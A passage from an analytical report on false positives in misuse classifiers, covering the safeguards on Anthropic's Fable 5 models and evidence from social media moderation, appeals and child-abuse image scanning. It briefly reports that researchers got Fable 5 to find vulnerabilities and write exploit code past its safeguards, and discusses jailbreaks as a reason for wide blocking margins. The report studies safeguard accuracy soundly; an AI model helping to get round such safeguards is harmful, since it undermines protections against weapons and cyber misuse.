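| 0.38% | 38,000 | 950 | 0.37% | 2.5% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 950 | 0.04% | 19% |

As long as misuse is very rare, a different base rate would hardly change the false-positive rates, but it would change the precision figures. If misuse were ten times rarer, the newer version's precision would be about 2%.

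A classifier can also treat a small group very badly while its overall refusal rate stays tiny. If it refused half of the poison-bottle conversations in the worked case and nothing else, the overall rate would be 0.05%.

The refusal rate can fall even if the classifier hasn't improved, because people it repeatedly flags may stop using the system, which removes their conversations from the traffic. The classifier is still just as likely to flag similar people who arrive later.

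### Requests and sessions

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. That looks a hundred times worse than 0.05%, but a session can contain many requests, and one flag is enough for the whole session to count. If flags fell independently on requests, a 5% session rate could correspond to very different rates per request:

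| Requests in each session | Share of requests flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

A programmer working with an AI agent can easily make a hundred requests in a session. Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects than the earlier ones, so they were almost certainly stricter, but the two published figures can't show how much stricter they were.

At launch, Anthropic's classifiers blocked almost all biology requests, yet fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback for any reason. So sessions with a biology question can't have made up much more than 5% of the total. People in those sessions faced a flag rate near 100%, at least 20 times the average. Nearly all of them presumably meant no harm, so by the intent standard their over-representation ratio was also around 20 or higher.

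Anthropic also pointed out that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. This is true and useful for someone who writes spreadsheets, but the average across all users was almost irrelevant to someone who studies frogs.

### Fable 5 from June to August

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it blocked far more with Fable 5 because it was now worried about well-resourced attackers who wanted help with risky research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shell of an adeno-associated virus, a virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Models of this class beat specialised protein models at the task without specific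 training, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

The classifiers therefore covered most of biology and chemistry, along with cybersecurity and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When one fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that Anthropic would send questions on biological and chemical research and on cybersecurity to an earlier model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company expected fewer benign requests to be rerouted as testing continued after the launch.

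In cybersecurity, false positives rose at first. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The model came back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said the new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

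Anthropic didn't think the technique was very dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It described the episode as routine defensive work at the edge of what the safeguards were meant to stop. If that is right, programmers faced extra false positives for very little reduction in harm.

Besides any harm it did, this miss led to a 19-day suspension of Anthropic's best public model. Under the decision rule described earlier, an operator that fears another suspension will set its threshold lower than the danger of the requests alone would justify.

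In July, many users thought that the returned model had become less capable. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), BridgeBench, an outside benchmarking group, reran its tests and found that the model hadn't changed. A classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users can mistake a good model with an overactive classifier for a worse model, even when a notice accompanies each switch.

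Before updating its biology safeguards, Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful content and on research with possible harmful uses. In testing, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give doctors more support. The update reached Anthropic's apps and developer platform on 6 August, and customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it later.

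The safeguards still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, with the newer Claude Opus 5 answering blocked questions instead. If the classifier blocked these subjects as often as before, they caused at most 15% of the original biology fallbacks, because the update cut the total by 85%. They may also account for most of the fallbacks that remain. The update could therefore have helped the great majority of people with biology questions while changing nothing for a collector who asks about the arsenic compound on an old label.

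### What fell by 60% and by 85%

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and announced further reductions. Here are its main figures, with what each one counts:

| Date | Figure | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| June | under 5% | sessions in which the safeguards triggered |
| August | about 85% fewer | biology-related fallbacks, in testing |
| September | 85% fewer | flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine |
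| September | 60% fewer | false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards |
| September | about 60% fewer | cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |

The two biology figures describe the same update, but the September wording is narrower. The reduction in flags on elementary and medical questions doesn't apply to research, and *Made with Fable 5.1* states that Anthropic still sends life sciences research and development questions to its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) omitted this distinction and reported 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", which a working biologist could reasonably take to include research.

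The cybersecurity interventions include correct flags as well as false ones. If false positives and interventions both fell by about 60%, then either correct flags fell by a similar share, or precision was so low that correct flags barely affected the total. The two figures may also cover different users, since only one is specific to Claude Code.

Anthropic attributes part of the 60% drop to a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked. This is a real improvement for the people affected. By the policy standard, though, a flag that the old rules called for was never a false positive, so removing it can't reduce false positives. Anthropic seems to be using the harm standard, which is closer to what users care about, but the 60% then combines the effects of a more accurate classifier and a more permissive rule.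 The size of each effect matters to the next group that wants relief, because an operator can relax a rule in a day, whereas improving accuracy takes research.

None of these reductions comes with a starting rate. A 60% reduction could take a person from ten interruptions a day to four, or from one a month to one every two or three months.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage cybersecurity screen. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), checks all traffic and sends anything that seems related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system combines that model's assessment with the probe's result to decide whether to block the conversation. Reusing the probe's result may help to catch attacks, but it makes the two stages' errors less independent.

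To measure false positives on defensive work, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Claude Sonnet 5's did. Anthropic had widened the safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

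This is better evidence than a list of prompts written by researchers, because the sessions came from real users. But a language model labeled which sessions were innocent and, as with Clio, it may mistake the same harmless sessions for misuse as the classifier does. The sample also contained only traffic related to cybersecurity, so it can't show how often the safeguards interrupt unrelated work.

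There is some evidence that misuse classifiers interrupt harmless work. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests AI agents on 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". paddo checked the tasks' subjects and found no cybersecurity among them.

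The gap amounts to three or four tasks out of 66. paddo cites a standard error of about two points for each model and concludes that the gap is real. That is a little too confident, because if the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be nearly three points, and the 5.1-point gap is less than twice that. However, both models attempted the same tasks, which probably makes the comparison more precise, and Anthropic itself blames the safeguards. These false positives almost certainly exist, but their number is uncertain because the gap counts only cases where the switch to Opus 4.8 turned a success into a failure.

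The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. That result is for the model without the Fable classifiers, so it doesn't describe what a Fable 5.1 user would experience.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer the model to everyone. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two versions.

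### Arguments over the safety margin

One of Anthropic's arguments for its wide margin is that a miss could be catastrophic, while a false flag usually means the user gets an answer from a slightly older model. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make biological weapons abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. The company also cites a 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

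A second argument concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its safeguards into allowing what they should block. Many jailbreaks work only on one narrow kind of request. If the classifier also blocks a wide range of nearly harmless requests similar to the dangerous ones, someone who finds a small gap will usually get answers only to nearly harmless requests. Flagging innocent questions can therefore make dangerous answers harder to get, even though no single one of those flags protects anyone directly. Calculations based on false positives leave out this benefit.

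Anthropic also compares the wide margin with the alternative of holding the model back for weeks or months. On that comparison, even the biologists lost little, because they would have been using Opus 4.8 for biology with or without the launch.

The critics mostly don't dispute the danger. paddo's complaint is that customers are buying a combination of model, classifier and fallback, whose benchmark score is, in paddo's words, "the score of the model you are allowed". paddo credits Anthropic for publishing results with the safeguards switched on, but thinks the points lost on Terminal-Bench were lost on work that the safeguards were never supposed to affect.

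Others have complained about reliability. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI providers, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Perla isn't a neutral source, since his business benefits when customers use several providers. But Axios also described the interventions as a major criticism among developers, and Anthropic said it was responding to customers on safeguards, price and data retention.

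In June, the argument that a wide margin was better than a delayed launch was convincing, but it weakened over the summer. By August, Anthropic had a classifier that removed about 85% of biology fallbacks and, in its own checks, still generally flagged dangerous material. Most of the fallbacks it removed had therefore prevented little direct harm. Anthropic could not have known this before doing the work, and the lost buffer against jailbreaks may matter. But from then on, the alternative to the wide margin was a narrower one that already worked, which made the case for the wide margin much weaker.

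The claim that a fallback does little harm also depends on the task. An answer from Opus 5 is probably fine for a single question about symptoms, but the situation is different for an agent partway through a long job. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 and 5.1 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. Automatic fallback is off by default for developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface, so a flag stops the request unless they have set fallback up.

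Anthropic's stakes argument therefore works well for chat questions, but less well for long automated jobs, where a false flag can waste hours of work. But if an operator set a higher threshold for those jobs, attackers would move to them.

### Flags that come back

Fable's classifiers read stored memory as well as the latest message. If Claude has saved a note that a user collects strychnine bottles, the classifiers may read the word "strychnine" whenever Claude consults its memory, including in a conversation about insuring the collection. Nobody has published a test of how often this happens, but one fact about a person could plausibly cause flags in many separate conversations this way.

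Repetition within a conversation is better documented. After a fallback, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic says the same safeguards may trigger again if the user switches back while the original request is still in the conversation. One question about a poison can therefore affect every later message, though Anthropic's session figure would count this as one session with a fallback.

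Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message before trying again. This often works, but a collector who deletes the word "strychnine" also deletes the subject of the question. Attackers also reword requests until one gets through, so an operator that watches for repeated attempts could mistake an irritated hobbyist for someone testing the safeguards.

Users may also have to pay for some blocked requests. The rules depend on when the block happens and on the subject:

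- If a biology, distillation or frontier AI development classifier blocks a request before Claude begins to answer, Anthropic charges for it.
- If a classifier for another subject, such as cybersecurity, blocks a request at that point, there is no charge.
- If the block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and for whatever Claude had already written.
- If Opus then answers, Anthropic charges for that separately at the Opus price, with a credit for part of the extra processing cost.

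Anthropic says it charges for early blocks in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words), a blocked request in a 20,000-token conversation costs at most 20 cents. The devoted collector in the earlier example, who would expect sixty such blocks a year, would pay at most $12.

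The reasoning behind the charge is more troubling than the amount. Biology's low false-positive rate depends on the standard Anthropic used. A rule that covers all of toxicology will have few false positives if flags are judged against the policy, and Anthropic could then use that low rate to justify charging the people the broad rule affects most.

Anthropic's help page asks users to send feedback if a block seems unrelated to the listed subjects, or if their legitimate work in those subjects keeps getting blocked, and Anthropic uses the reports to narrow the safeguards. The wording allows for reports about hobbies, but as with appeals, people who have given up don't send them. Anthropic also keeps traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to find false positives. This traffic is a better source of evidence than complaints, as long as someone checks the rare topics. Some business customers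 can now avoid this retention, which protects their privacy but may make mistakes in their traffic harder for Anthropic to find.

### Verification, and people without an institution

When an operator can't tell from the text of a request who is asking, it can try to find out separately. Anthropic does this through two programmes that give approved users models with looser safeguards.

The Life Sciences Verification Programme is for professionals in research and development. In June, Anthropic planned to begin with a small number of researchers from life science organisations. By September, in partnership with the US government, it had enrolled the first participants for Mythos 5.1, which was open only to a set of American organisations. All safeguards unrelated to the life sciences still apply to participants.

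The Cyber Verification Programme, which is for defensive security work, originally loosened the safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now also apply to use Mythos 5.1. Membership may not solve every problem. paddo found one online commenter who claimed to be in the programme but said Fable was still unusable for detection engineering (writing rules that spot attacks). Another commenter said that Anthropic lifts safeguards for an organisation, not for individual users. paddo rightly treats both comments as anecdotes.

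In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as available to vetted individuals and organisations. Its November announcement invites organisations to apply. Whether or not individuals can apply, the programmes suit people whose profession can be checked. A company can show its registration and a university can confirm who works there, but a hobbyist who restores old poison bottles has nothing comparable to show and isn't doing research and development.

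Hobbyists can accept the answer from Opus, edit the message, or turn off automatic switching and decide each time what to do. Anthropic expects Opus to give a helpful answer to most legitimate requests that Fable blocks. That is probably true for the collector, since working out which arsenic compound an 1890s label refers to and advising someone to wear gloves don't require the most capable model. A fallback is far better for such a person than a refusal.

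Amateurs who do technical work are in a worse position. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the high-risk group, which includes bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders, many of whom work alone, to find flaws in their products. Other hobbies are less affected. Anthropic counts questions about historical vulnerabilities and the study of how malicious software works as benign, and treats modifying or cheating at games as outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers.

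Someone who wants to find flaws in the software of an old games console has a similar problem. The source code is usually unavailable, so they must work from the compiled program. Fable 5.1 allows vulnerability discovery in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often work without the source. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for looking for flaws in compiled programs. A lone enthusiast can apply to the Cyber Verification Programme if the purpose is defensive, but curiosity about an old console may not qualify.

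Verification can also make unverified users look more suspicious. Suppose a service has 10,000 benign conversations about toxicology a year and 100 that are misuse, so about 1% are misuse. If professionals account for 8,000 of the benign conversations and move to a verified programme, 2,000 benign conversations remain alongside the same 100 cases of misuse, and the misuse share rises to nearly 5%. The remaining hobbyists and students have not changed their behaviour, but an operator that updates its estimates correctly would have better grounds for flagging them. It would also hear fewer complaints, because the professionals, who have the most influence, would no longer be in the group being flagged.

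Verification is still useful because it removes thousands of false positives and uses evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of a message. But it can't fully solve the problem for niche interests, since institutions often have no reason to certify a hobby. For requests with limited potential for harm, an operator could accept weaker evidence, such as a long account history that fits the hobby. An impostor could also build such a history, but few would take the time just to ask when a bottle was made.

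### When reviewers can't tell

The precision estimates above all assume that someone can eventually tell which flagged conversations were misuse. This can be difficult. Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological misuse describes about 35 research efforts over 30 days, and Anthropic could not determine what the people behind them intended.

Reviewers might still be able to judge these cases by the policy or harm standard, but each case remains unresolved under the intent standard, and more careful reading may not resolve it.

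A few dozen unresolved cases would hardly affect a false-positive rate calculated over millions of conversations, but they could greatly change an estimate of how common misuse is. Suppose an operator confirmed ten cases of biological misuse in a month and couldn't resolve another 35. The true number among these 45 cases could be anywhere from 10 to 45. If all 45 came from flags, and another 55 flags were clearly mistaken, precision would be between 10% and 45%.

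The operator still has to decide what to do about the 35. If it trains the next classifier on them as misuse, that classifier will learn to flag whatever those researchers had in common, which may be only an unusual subject. Labeling them all as benign may teach the classifier to ignore a careful attacker. The operator could also leave them out of training and keep them in a separate category, which would at least avoid recording a guess as a fact.

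## Field evidence: content moderation and school monitoring

Social media platforms were screening posts long before AI companies screened chatbot conversations, and some of their best-known mistakes involve harmless hobbies such as bottle collecting. These cases show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. The evidence on frequency comes from figures that the platforms now publish, many of them because European law requires it.

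### Chess players and gardeners

On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked a popular chess channel while its owner, Antonio Radić, was presenting a podcast on the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. YouTube cited "harmful and dangerous" content, gave no further reason and restored the channel within 24 hours. Radić guessed that talk of "black against white" had set off a filter, but YouTube never confirmed this.

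Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, tested whether the guess was plausible. They collected 681,995 comments from five chess channels on YouTube and ran two hate-speech classifiers on them. One was trained on the 2017 tweets in which Sap and colleagues found a dialect bias, and the other on posts from a white supremacist forum. They then read 100 of the comments each classifier flagged.

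| | Trained on tweets | Trained on forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chess comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Flags on hate speech | 5% | 15% |
| Flags on harmless comments | 87% | 82% |
| Unclear | 8% | 3% |

In a larger sample of 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged, 82.4% were not hate speech. One of the harmless comments began "White's attack on Black is brutal."

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh call the 82.4% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong, so it measures precision. Neither classifier was YouTube's own. The one trained on tweets wrongly flagged only about 1.1% of all the chess comments, and the other about 0.35%. Precision was low largely because chess fans post so little hate speech. The study did not run the same classifiers on comments about another subject, such as cooking, so it can't show whether chess vocabulary attracts extra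 flags. Words like "black" and "attack" probably did contribute, but they must also appear in many chess comments that neither classifier flagged.

The cause is clearer in the gardeners' case. WNY Gardeners is a Facebook group in western New York with more than 7,500 members. According to The Independent, Facebook's algorithms sometimes flagged the word "hoe", apparently treating the tool's name as a misspelled insult. NPR's *Facebook Flags Gardening Group For Violating Its Standards* (2021) describes one such comment, in which a member named a "push-pull hoe" as a favourite weeding tool. Another flagged comment gave advice on garden insects: "kill them all; drown them in soapy water."

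One of the moderators worried because Facebook can close a whole group if its members or administrators break the rules too many times. A false flag on one member therefore counts against the whole hobby group. Nobody outside Facebook knows how many comments about hoes it let through, so this case, though well documented, can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

### Meta's count of its own mistakes

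Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%.

Meta has since published measured figures. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it reported precision of over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, and said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

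These figures are far better than the 1.9% precision in the worked case, mainly because rule-breaking on social media is much more common than 1 in 10,000. Meta removes a little under 1% of what people post, and most of those removals are correct.

Even a small false positive rate affects many people at this scale. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted at least 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, a combined total of more than 570,000 a day.

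Meta measures precision by having people relabel a sample of the items it removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may check an item, with a third to break ties. (The page's example mistakenly describes a precision of 98% to 99% as 9,800 to 9,900 mistakes in 10,000 removals, when those are the numbers of correct removals.) The labellers apply Meta's rules, so this is precision by the policy standard. Because the sample contains only removed items, it can't be used to estimate what share of harmless posts about a given subject Meta takes down.

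Overall precision can also be high when precision for a less common kind of violation is low. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. Suppose that 95% of 300 million spam removals were right, but only half of 8 million removals for violence. Overall precision would still be about 94%. The separate figure for violence would be more relevant to a gardener whose posts about drowning beetles could be mistaken for violent content. Meta avoids this problem in its count of false positives by measuring precision for each kind of violation, then adding up the mistakes.

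It is also hard to tell how much Meta has improved since Kaplan's estimate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. But Meta had also relaxed some rules and limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that removals of hateful content on Facebook fell to their lowest level since 2018. If a company removes half as many posts with the same precision, it makes half as many mistakes. Posts that the relaxed rules allow also no longer count as correct removals or missed violations.

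Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. It did not say which users the bug affected.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to appeal moderation decisions and makes platforms report the results. In its first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

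Services vary widely in how often they reverse decisions on appeal. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the official reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok reversed 46% of the decisions that users appealed, YouTube 10% and the online shop SHEIN 94%. These rates don't show whose classifiers are most accurate, because the services differ in what they remove, who appeals and how readily they reverse a decision.

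The appeal figures for different policies within one service are easier to interpret. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives removals, appeals and restored posts in the EU for the first half of 2025, from which one can calculate these shares:

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of removals restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1.58 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
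| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.88 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Child exploitation, abuse and nudity | 0.38 million | 15% | 46% | 6.8% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1.61 million | 13% | 39% | 5.2% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |

Facebook restored about 2.5% of the posts it removed for cybersecurity and the same share of those it removed for hateful conduct, but a much larger share of the cybersecurity appeals succeeded. If everyone with a good case appealed, about 2.5% of the cybersecurity removals were mistakes. If the people who did not appeal had equally good cases, 94% were mistakes. The true rate could be almost anywhere between the two, while the same reasoning gives a range of 2.5% to 12% for hateful conduct. These shares are approximate because some appeals concern earlier removals. Meta also cautions that not every restored post was removed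 by mistake and that not every mistaken removal is reversed.

The company also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. This was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, but for ordinary Facebook posts in the EU's 24 official languages it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7%. The rate for every language is above 4.1%, presumably because the combined figure includes many items other than ordinary Facebook posts. The combined figure is therefore very misleading for someone who posts in Italian, where the rate was 23.1%.

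Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. Maynard counts 7,770 such decisions in the second half of 2025, of which 85.5% went against the platform. Records from one of these bodies suggest that many of those were default decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the user won by default because the platform never supplied the disputed content. When the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

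It overturned 52% of nearly 600 decisions to remove a post. It also overturned 63% of decisions to leave a reported post up, so the platforms were wrongly keeping many posts as well. Both percentages cover only disputed decisions, so they don't measure the error rate of ordinary moderation.

Appealing carries a risk, because the law lets platforms suspend users who keep making "manifestly unfounded" complaints. By Maynard's count, YouTube did so 1.5 million times in six months. Many of those complaints were probably baseless, but a hobbyist whom a classifier repeatedly flags would also complain repeatedly, and those complaints would look unfounded if reviewers made the same mistake as the classifier.

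### Accuracy figures that don't fit together

Platforms must now also report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gathered these figures from eight platforms for the second half of 2025, and most of them looked excellent.

Those three rates, if they describe the same set of items, also determine what share of the items broke the rules. The last column gives the result for four of the platforms:

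| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | none possible |

YouTube's figures are a real example of the accuracy problem described earlier. According to YouTube, its system missed nearly every violation but still classified 98.9% of items correctly, because about 99% of all items were harmless.

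X and TikTok seem to have tested their systems mostly on violations, perhaps on material the systems had already picked out. If TikTok's figures are consistent, its classifier flagged more than half of the few harmless items in the test. Such a sample doesn't show how often the system flags ordinary videos.

Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, since a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least about 90%. The company may have averaged separate results for different countries. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported their figures by country, although the rules ask for them by language.

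The platforms' counts are unreliable too. Platforms must publish totals and also report each moderation decision to a public database. For the second half of 2025, YouTube's published total was 29.95 million actions taken against users' content on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database had only about 170,000. LinkedIn's published total was 4 million such actions, and the database had 150,000. Trujillo and colleagues attribute these gaps to inconsistent reporting practices, which make it risky to compare platforms or to read much into year-to-year changes.

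### Whose posts get removed

None of these reports records who the affected users are, but Haimson and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users in the United States about removals they had experienced. Political conservatives, transgender people and black people reported more removals than others.

But the groups had lost different kinds of posts. Conservatives often described posts that broke the platforms' rules, such as misinformation or hate speech. Transgender users described rule-abiding posts that platforms had removed as "adult", and black users described posts about racism and racial justice. Groups with similar removal rates could therefore have very different false-positive rates when judged by the platforms' rules, as in the dialect experiments.

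The survey relies on what people remembered and chose to report, and the researchers could not check the removed posts against the platforms' records. It also doesn't measure how many posts on the same subjects stayed up. Its most useful result is the contrast between the kinds of content, because a count of removals alone would not have shown it.

When reviewing removed posts, the Appeals Centre disagreed with platforms most often about restricted goods and services, overturning 65 of 100 removals. On Facebook, this policy covers drugs and firearms. A collector of antique weapons or poison bottles could plausibly have posts removed under such a policy, but the centre doesn't publish how many of the 65 cases involved hobbies.

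One case did involve an unusual line of work. In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes appealed after Facebook removed a picture. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the appeal.

### The cartoon in the matching bank

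Some moderation systems look for copies of known material instead of judging each post afresh. Meta calls its version Media Matching Service banks. When a human reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank, and software then finds and removes other copies. The Oversight Board is an independent panel that reviews Meta's decisions. Its *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how such a system can repeat one mistake across many posts.

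In September 2020, a user in Colombia posted a cartoon resembling the crest of the national police. It showed three officers with batons beating and kicking someone who lay bleeding on the ground. Meta removed the post in January 2022 because it matched an image in a bank of prohibited images. The cartoon criticised the police and broke no rule, so adding it to the bank had been a mistake.

The software kept removing every copy of the cartoon it found. Of the users whose posts it removed, 215 appealed, and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal restored one user's post but left the image in the bank, so the software could keep removing other people's copies. This continued until the Oversight Board took up the case. Meta then restored the original post and others like it.

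Of the 215 people who appealed after Meta removed their posts of the same drawing, about 211 won. The appeals process corrected those removals, but nobody had connected it to the part of the system that caused the error. About four people lost, perhaps because of something else in their posts or because reviewers reached different conclusions about the drawing. The total number of wrong removals is unknown because the count includes only people who appealed.

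The Board recommended that Meta recheck any banked image with many successful appeals, set a time limit for removing wrongly banked images and publish the banks' error rates for each policy. It was particularly concerned that Meta did not measure the banks' accuracy by policy. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, described early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to find the cause of repeated false positives. According to Meta's 2025 report on Facebook, engineers now monitor appeals and recheck banked items with abnormal results.

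An operator could use the same idea with classifiers. If reviewers keep clearing flags about poison bottles, the operator has reason to examine how the classifier handles that topic, as well as clearing individual collectors. This works only if enough people appeal for the pattern to show.

### Scanning for images of child sexual abuse

Platforms search for child sexual abuse material in two main ways. One compares files with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have identified. The other uses a classifier to recognise abuse in images that nobody has reviewed. American companies must report apparent abuse material that they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police.

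Most harmless photographs of children are never flagged, but a mistaken flag can lead to a lost account, a damaged reputation and a police investigation. In August 2022, Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported the case of a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark. In February 2021, Mark's toddler had a swollen groin, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. His phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account. He lost his email, photographs and phone number.

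The San Francisco police obtained his data from Google and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account. The flag was a false positive by the intent standard, and also by the harm standard because the picture helped a doctor treat a sick child. But no one could tell from the image alone that a nurse had asked for it.

Police records give some idea of how common unusable reports are. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (2022) obtained figures on 4,192 reports that the Irish police received from the American centre in 2020:

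| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as abuse material | 852 | 20.3% |
| Actionable | 409 | 9.7% |
| Not abuse material | 471 | 11.2% |

The rows overlap in part and don't cover every report. By that count, only 11.2% of reports were clear false positives, though critics of scanning tend to quote the 20.3% as if the other four-fifths concerned innocent people. A report can also fail because it contains too little information to trace anyone, because the police can't determine a person's age, or because the law differs between countries. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office found that nearly half of about 205,000 reports from the centre in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law, which doesn't mean that nearly half of the people reported were innocent.

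Police figures also can't provide a false-positive rate for the scanners, because nobody publishes how many harmless family photographs the companies scan. The figures omit mistakes that end in a ban without a police referral, as well as abuse that the scanners miss.

Real abuse material is not rare in absolute terms. Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, over 2 million of them about photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared. Meta gives no figures on what the police did with the reports. The volume makes it hard to argue for switching the scanning off, but if even 1% of the reports were mistaken, that would be about 26,000 mistaken reports in three months.

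In 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta had wrongly banned them for child exploitation. Meta reinstated the accounts of three accused Instagram users after the BBC took up their cases, but people without a journalist's help could wait a long time. Between June 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions for all reasons. More than 5,000 were eligible, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. The centre overturned the suspension in 35% of those cases.

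That 35% comes from a very small and possibly unrepresentative sample. The centre also doesn't review cases about child sexual abuse material, so users who face the gravest accusation can't appeal there.

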